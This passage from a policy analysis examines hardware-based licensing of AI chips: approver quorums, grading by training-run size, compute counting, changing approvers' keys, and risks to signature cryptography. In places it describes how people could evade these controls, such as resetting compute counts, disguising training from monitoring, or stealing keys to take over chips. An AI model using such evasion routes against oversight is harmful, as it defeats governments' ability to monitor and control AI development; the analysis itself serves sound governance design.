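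2. **Hidden chips.** A host falsely reports chips as stolen and tries to run them at a secret site. The host signs, but the others have the chips on a list of losses and refuse. The chips should stop.
3. **Stolen key.** A thief steals one approver's key and signs licenses for smuggled chips. No other approver signs. The chips should stop.

| Rule | Trade dispute | Hidden chips | Stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
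| Vendor alone | Stop (wrong) | Stop | Run (wrong) |
| Exporter alone | Stop (wrong) | Stop | Run (wrong) |
| Host alone | Run | Run (wrong) | Run (wrong) |
| Agency alone | Run | Stop | Run (wrong) |
| Three of four, vendor obeys exporter | Stop (wrong) | Stop | Stop |
| Three of four, vendor independent | Run | Stop | Stop |
| Agency and either state | Run | Stop | Stop |
| Agency alone, or both states | Run | Stop | Run (wrong) if the key is the agency's |

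No single approver gives the right result in all three cases. Requiring approval from the agency and either the exporting or the host state does, and so does requiring any three of the four parties if the vendor can defy its own government. Requiring any two of the agency and the two states would also work.

The table favors the agency by assuming that it exists and judges correctly. Under "agency and either state", a host that wants its chips to run will always supply the state signature, so for that host the agency decides alone. The rule therefore has the same ratings as an agency-only rule. Its verification strength is high if the United States and China both belong and inspectors have access, but its sovereignty rating is low to moderate. It improves on an agency-only rule because a corrupt official or a thief with the agency's key can't license anything without a state's help.

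Under the "agency alone, or both states" rule, a host's chips stop only if both the agency and the exporter refuse. That would raise sovereignty to moderate or somewhat higher. Verification strength would fall to moderate, because a mistake or theft at the agency would be enough to license a chip.

Theft is more dangerous if the thief is also an approver. A host that stole the agency's key could license its own chips under either of these rules. If three of the four had to approve, it would need to steal two keys. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would unlock only one batch.

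If an attacker destroyed the agency's key and all its backups, the rule "agency and either state" would stop each chip when its license ran out. Under "agency alone, or both states", the two states could together keep the chips running.

### When the exporter is also the host

All three cases assume that one state exports the chips and another hosts them. For most of the world's AI computing, the same state fills both roles. Most of that computing is in American clusters, which mainly use chips from American vendors. China likewise fills both roles when a Chinese data center uses Huawei chips.

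For an Nvidia chip in Texas, the United States would have the exporter's and host's votes, and probably the vendor's too. With all three, it could secretly issue a license under the three-of-four rule without the agency. It could also do so under a two-of-three rule, or under "agency alone, or both states", because it would be both the exporting state and the host state. China could do the same for Huawei's chips. Each country would be promising to limit its AI development under a licensing system that it controlled at home.

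Of the quorums considered here, only "agency and either state" would still require an outside signature. The United States would be very unlikely to accept it, because it would give the agency a veto over American data centers. The alternative is to replace one of the domestic votes with a rival's, which brings back the problem of major powers vetoing each other. A mixed quorum is therefore most useful for exported chips, such as Nvidia's chips in Malaysia or Brazil, and least useful for the two countries whose compliance matters most.

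### Stricter quorums for large training runs

The better rule also depends on what the chip is doing. Wrongly stopping a hospital's chips for a week might do more harm than wrongly letting them run, while the opposite could be true of the largest training run ever attempted. Like the quorum for rival states, a mixed quorum could be graded, requiring two of four signatures for ordinary work and three of four for very large training runs. If the approvers err independently at the illustrative rates, the more harmful mistake would happen 0.37% of the time for both kinds of work.

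Requiring two signatures for ordinary work and more for large training runs would help in a trade dispute. If the exporter refused to sign and the vendor followed its lead, the host and the agency could still license ordinary work, and the dispute would stop only the host's large training runs. A host hiding chips, or a thief with one stolen key, would have only one signature and so couldn't license any work alone.

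In return, the bloc could license ordinary work by itself. A vendor and exporter that wanted to help a cheat could therefore do so until the cheat tried to train a large model.

The IMF already uses different thresholds for different decisions. Its Board of Governors usually needs 50% of the votes, but some important matters need 85%. Petróczy calculates that a threshold of 58% or 59% would bring the 191 members' power closest to their shares of the votes. States designing a graded quorum should work out the balance of power separately for each threshold, because the same votes can carry more power at one threshold than at another.

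The quorum could also require more signatures to start a training run than to continue it. If a run needed three signatures to begin and two to continue, a single approver that changed its mind halfway through couldn't stop it. Chandra and colleagues use a similar rule in their model, where an AI agent needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue, so that small changes in support don't keep switching it on and off. They also recommend that a decision to halt lead to a pause and a review, not an instant shutdown.

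To apply graded quorums, a chip has to know that it is part of a large training run. Petrie's basic off-switch circuits can't tell, but a flexHEG might. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the following method:

1. The security hardware beside each AI chip starts with an empty memory and a count of zero, then counts the chip's operations.
2. It also keeps a list of every other chip whose work could have influenced its data, with a count for each.
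3. When it sends data to another chip, it sends the list too.
4. The receiving hardware adds any new chips to its own list. For chips it already has, it keeps the higher count.

Listing each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a separate count for each chip, the total is correctly 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that AI chips normally exchange.

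A developer might try to reset the count by saving a partly trained model and loading it into a new run as if it were outside data. The hardware could require an auditor's explanation for large amounts of outside data, or make the developer wait before using it. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the wait were three months, reaching ten times the limit this way would take more than two years.

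A simpler method is to look for patterns in power use, network traffic and memory use. Ansari reports that software using such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when cloud customers weren't trying to hide it. Nobody has systematically tested this against people who disguise their work, as a developer facing a stricter quorum would have reason to do.

Counting also misses some ways of making a model more capable. Ansari lists loopholes in training thresholds that other researchers have found. A developer could fine-tune an existing model, transfer abilities from a larger one, enlarge a model after its initial training, or give a finished model more computing power to answer questions. A chip could count some of this work if it kept the records attached to each model, but the extra computing for answers would look like ordinary use and need only two signatures.

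Deciding where to set the compute threshold is harder. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risks, so states might start with that figure. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are safe. If developers learned to train dangerous models across many small clusters, governments might have to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or permit only smaller ones. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

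Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as thresholds fall, controls on registered chips will remain workable but cost more, while finding hidden chips will become infeasible. A lower threshold would also bring more ordinary research under the three-of-four rule, where an exporter could block it if the vendor followed the exporter's orders.

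## Can the voters be changed after the chips are sold?

Every voting rule discussed so far uses a list of approvers chosen before the chips left the factory. The chips may then run for five years or more, long enough for a state to quit the agreement or have its key stolen. Designers can make the list permanent or let later signatures change it.

Petrie's off-switch design makes the choice of voters permanent. The voters' public keys are part of the circuit pattern, so all chips made from one set of production masks (the stencils that print the circuit) carry the same keys. The keys could instead be written into each chip after manufacture, but Petrie worries that somebody could then write the wrong ones, by mistake or on purpose. A buyer who has checked the design knows that no government can later add a key or lower the number of signatures required. But a key that turns out to be a bad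 choice also stays for as long as the chip works.

If states choose the wrong voters for one generation of chips, they could correct the list in the next generation and wait until the old chips are no longer useful for leading AI development. *Part II* of the flexHEG report, on technical options (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), cites an estimate that this happens between 2.7 and 3.9 years after a new generation launches. The old chips would still be useful for ordinary work.

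In a flexHEG, by contrast, a properly signed update can replace the approvers' keys stored in the supervising processor.

### Passing on a fixed key

Even if a chip's keys are fixed, the people who hold the matching private keys can change. A government could give an ally a copy of its private key. Approvers who have split one private key into shares can issue new shares to a different group without touching the chips.

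Suppose A, B and C each hold a share of a key, any two shares can sign a license, and C leaves. A and B can create new shares of the same key for themselves and a new member, D. But the old shares still work with each other, so C could sign licenses with anyone who kept an old share. C loses this ability only if A and B both delete their old shares, and neither can easily prove they have. So even if a chip's keys are fixed, its buyer can't be sure who holds them.

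### How an update could replace a voter

With a flexHEG, A and B could replace C openly. If updates need two of three signatures, the process that Petrie and Aarne describe would go like this:

1. A and B agree on new firmware for the supervising processor. Its list of approvers contains D's public key instead of C's.
2. Each of them signs a hash of the whole file, so nobody can alter the list afterwards.
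3. A data center downloads the file and the signatures, or somebody carries them in on a storage device.
4. The supervising processor computes the hash for itself. It ignores signatures from anyone not on its current list, counts each approver only once, and checks the signatures against its stored keys.
5. If it finds two valid signatures, it installs the file. From then on, D's signature counts and C's doesn't.

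An owner who preferred the old list could delay installing the update until the next license required it. With three-month licenses, C could keep its vote over some chips for up to three months.

An update can also change how many signatures the next one needs. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) allowed for this but listed the consequences of changing the voters as an open question. One consequence is that A and B could expel C even if C had kept the agreement. With nine approvers and majority rule, five could expel the other four. Three of the five could then expel the other two, and two of those three could expel the third, leaving two states in charge of everyone's chips.

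Changes to the voter list should probably require the supermajority that Petrie and Aarne suggest for whole-system updates, because whoever can change the list can eventually change everything else.

### Starting with one government

David Dalrymple is a computer scientist who helped to develop the flexHEG idea at ARIA, a British research agency. In *flexHEG*, a talk given in February 2025, he proposed that the hardware should allow "a quorum to change the quorum" (Dalrymple, 2025). He sees this as a way to get started, because control could begin with one government or a few and widen later without new chips. The United States could start with the only key, which would fit its existing power over exports, then add allies and eventually rivals.

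Changing the voters later would be difficult because the first government would have to give up power that had grown with every chip sold. It might do so to win over foreign buyers who fear a cutoff, or it might give China a key to American chips in return for an American key to Chinese ones. That trade is probably the best reason to share, but China would need enough governed chips to make it worthwhile.

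A government that is far ahead has less reason to share control. Aarne and Petrie note that their model of whether to break an agreement also applies to whether to join one, except that one side may start with a lead. With the same illustrative inputs as before, the first holder would share control only if it thought its chance of winning a race was below about 74%.

It could try to settle the matter in advance by building a promise into the chip. For example, the American signature could be sufficient until the end of 2029, after which every license would need two signatures from the United States, Japan and an international agency. That would require several things:

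- The schedule would have to be in a part of the chip's logic that no update can change. Otherwise the United States could cancel the handover in December 2029 by signing an update.
- The chip would need a clock that neither its owner nor the American government could hold back.
- Japan and the agency would need keys before the chip was assembled, or the permanent logic would have to specify how to add them. This is awkward if the agency doesn't exist yet.

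Dalrymple also wants updates to be able to restrict future policies irreversibly, so a government could make such a promise after the sale. But the promise would cover only the chips that carried it. The United States could still let those chips' licenses lapse before the handover, though that would anger its customers. It could also sell the next generation of chips without a promise.

### Permanent limits and ratchets

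The same kind of permanent logic could limit what later voters can do, which would help a state that doesn't know who those voters will be. The easiest limits to build are numerical ones that a chip can check, such as a rule that no update may set the cap on training runs below 10<sup>24</sup> operations. But a hostile majority could leave the cap alone and still count every operation twice, or slow all the chips by 90%.

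States would probably want to ban rules that unfairly favor some of them. Aarne and Petrie think it is hard to state such a principle precisely enough for a chip to apply. They also think limits on future rules are technically difficult to implement in general. A badly written limit could be worse than none, because nobody could correct it.

Aarne and Petrie find a ratchet, a limit that lets rules only become looser, more feasible. Making updates optional would have nearly the same effect, since owners would install only the ones that gave them more freedom. They imagine using a ratchet after a major AI accident, when governments agree that the danger is real but don't know how large it is. New chips would block all computations above a moderate size, and later updates would add exceptions for work that had proved safe. The first such chips might go to data centers that only run approved,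 finished models.

A ratchet would stop states from adding a restriction, introducing licensing later, or forcing owners to fix a security flaw. This is a drawback because states often learn about a danger after they have allowed it.

If states could add approvers but never remove them, existing approvers could keep their keys forever and still lose much of their power. Suppose A, B and C license chips by a two-of-three rule, and A gets an ally, D, added to the list. If the threshold stays at two, A and D can license any chip together. If it rises to three, they can block any license.

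### The Security Council's permanent seats

The UN Security Council shows how hard it can be to change voting rights when the countries that hold them must agree. The UN Charter gives five countries permanent seats and vetoes. Amending the charter requires a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five. The only change to the council's size took effect in 1965, when the number of elected seats rose from six to ten. Germany, Japan, India and Brazil have campaigned together for permanent seats for about two decades without success.

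Permanent seats on the UN Security Council have changed hands without an amendment, however. The Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, but the defeated government in Taiwan kept China's seat until the General Assembly recognized Beijing in 1971. Russia took over the Soviet seat within days in December 1991. The Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union, but diplomats read those names as the People's Republic of China and Russia. Nobody can reinterpret a public key this way. Whoever has the matching private key holds the vote until an update replaces the public key.

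### Four events that would test the list

The table compares three ways to treat the list, again with three states and a license that needs any two signatures.

| Event | Keys fixed in the circuit | Any two states can change the list | All three must agree to change the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state leaves | Its key still counts | The others replace it | It can block its own removal |
| A government is overthrown | Whoever has the key votes | The others choose which claimant to accept | Whoever has the key can block a change |
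| A thief copies one key | The thief keeps a vote | The others replace the key | All three can replace it together |
| The signature method becomes unsafe | No repair to the affected circuits | Repair is possible if the states act in time | Repair is possible if all three act in time |

If one state leaves and stops signing, the other two can still license chips, but each now has a veto. Under a three-of-three license rule, a departure would stop every chip. Designers could make an approver's vote lapse after, say, 90 days without a signature. That would deal with departures and lost keys, but an attacker could then remove an approver from the quorum by cutting off its communications for long enough.

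After a coup, both the new rulers and the exiled government might have copies of the key. The other two states could install a new key for the side they recognize, which would give them a say in another country's succession. If changes need all three signatures, the two states could still do this by making a deal with the side they prefer, since either claimant could supply the third signature.

Updatable keys make the theft of one key much less serious, because the states can use the other two to replace it. But a thief with two keys could sign an update that replaces all three states' keys with the thief's own, and the states would lose control of every chip that received it. With fixed keys, the same thief could license any chip but couldn't stop the states from licensing chips too. Requiring all three signatures for changes would prevent this takeover, but then a destroyed key with no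 backup could never be replaced, because the change would require that key's signature.

A larger group could choose something in between. With five approvers, a license might need three signatures and a change to the list of approvers might need four. The other four could then replace a state that had left or lost its key, but a bare majority couldn't expel anyone. A thief would need four keys to take control of the list. The United States and China would probably object, since each is likely to want a veto and the other four could expel either one.

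### When a signature method becomes unsafe

An unsafe signature method is worse than a stolen key because it can affect every approver at once. If someone can compute private keys from public ones, a five-of-nine rule offers little more protection than a single approver.

Recent findings make this less hypothetical. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind two standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. One of the standards, ML-DSA, is a signature method that chips could use to check licenses. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations even against the standards' smallest versions. The group, a panel of cryptographers, expects the attack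 to improve but still recommends moving to post-quantum methods.

Other findings remain secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American security agencies said on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography already in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI added on December 5 that the weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards. Nobody has officially named the affected methods, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects unconfirmed claims that they include P-256, a widely used elliptic curve.

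The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's reported research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards. Soghoian adds that NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods just six weeks after approving a report on the transition.

The blocks in Petrie's main design check licenses with ECDSA, one of the older methods, which relies on elliptic curves. Petrie doesn't name a curve, so even a confirmed attack on P-256 might not apply. But a large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA on any standard curve. Because the keys and the circuits that check them are both permanent, the affected blocks would then accept forged licenses for the rest of the chip's life. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports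 that the agency now stresses being able to replace cryptography as much as its strength, but the cryptography in Petrie's blocks can't be replaced.

Petrie anticipated the problem and suggested putting several kinds of block on each chip, so that one broken method wouldn't unlock it. Some blocks could use post-quantum signatures. Others could share a secret key with the approver, or avoid cryptographic algorithms altogether:

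1. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in a block and gives the approver a copy.
2. Each month the block asks for 50 of them, chosen at random, and the approver's reply is the license.
3. After five years of monthly licenses, an attacker who had recorded every reply would know at most about half the bits, and so would have to guess about 25 of the next 50.
4. That would take roughly 2<sup>25</sup> attempts. If the block allows one attempt a second, this is about a year.

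These backup blocks would best survive a mathematical breakthrough, but they are the hardest parts of the chip to put under shared control. If all the approvers had the same secret, any one of them could issue a license, so each would need its own secret in every block, or its own set of blocks. Whoever programmed the secrets could also keep a copy.

Petrie and Aarne recommend post-quantum signatures, and a flexHEG has more room for them. Dalrymple wants dedicated hardware for these signatures from the start, because the chips may need it during their lifetime. The review group advises combining methods with different mathematical foundations. One way to follow this advice would be to require two signatures from each approver, one based on lattices and one on hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both.

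If the hardware can support a new signature method, the approvers can also switch to it with an update. The update has to carry signatures that the chip already accepts, so the approvers must send it before anyone can forge those signatures. After that, a forger could also send the chips an update with a different list of voters.
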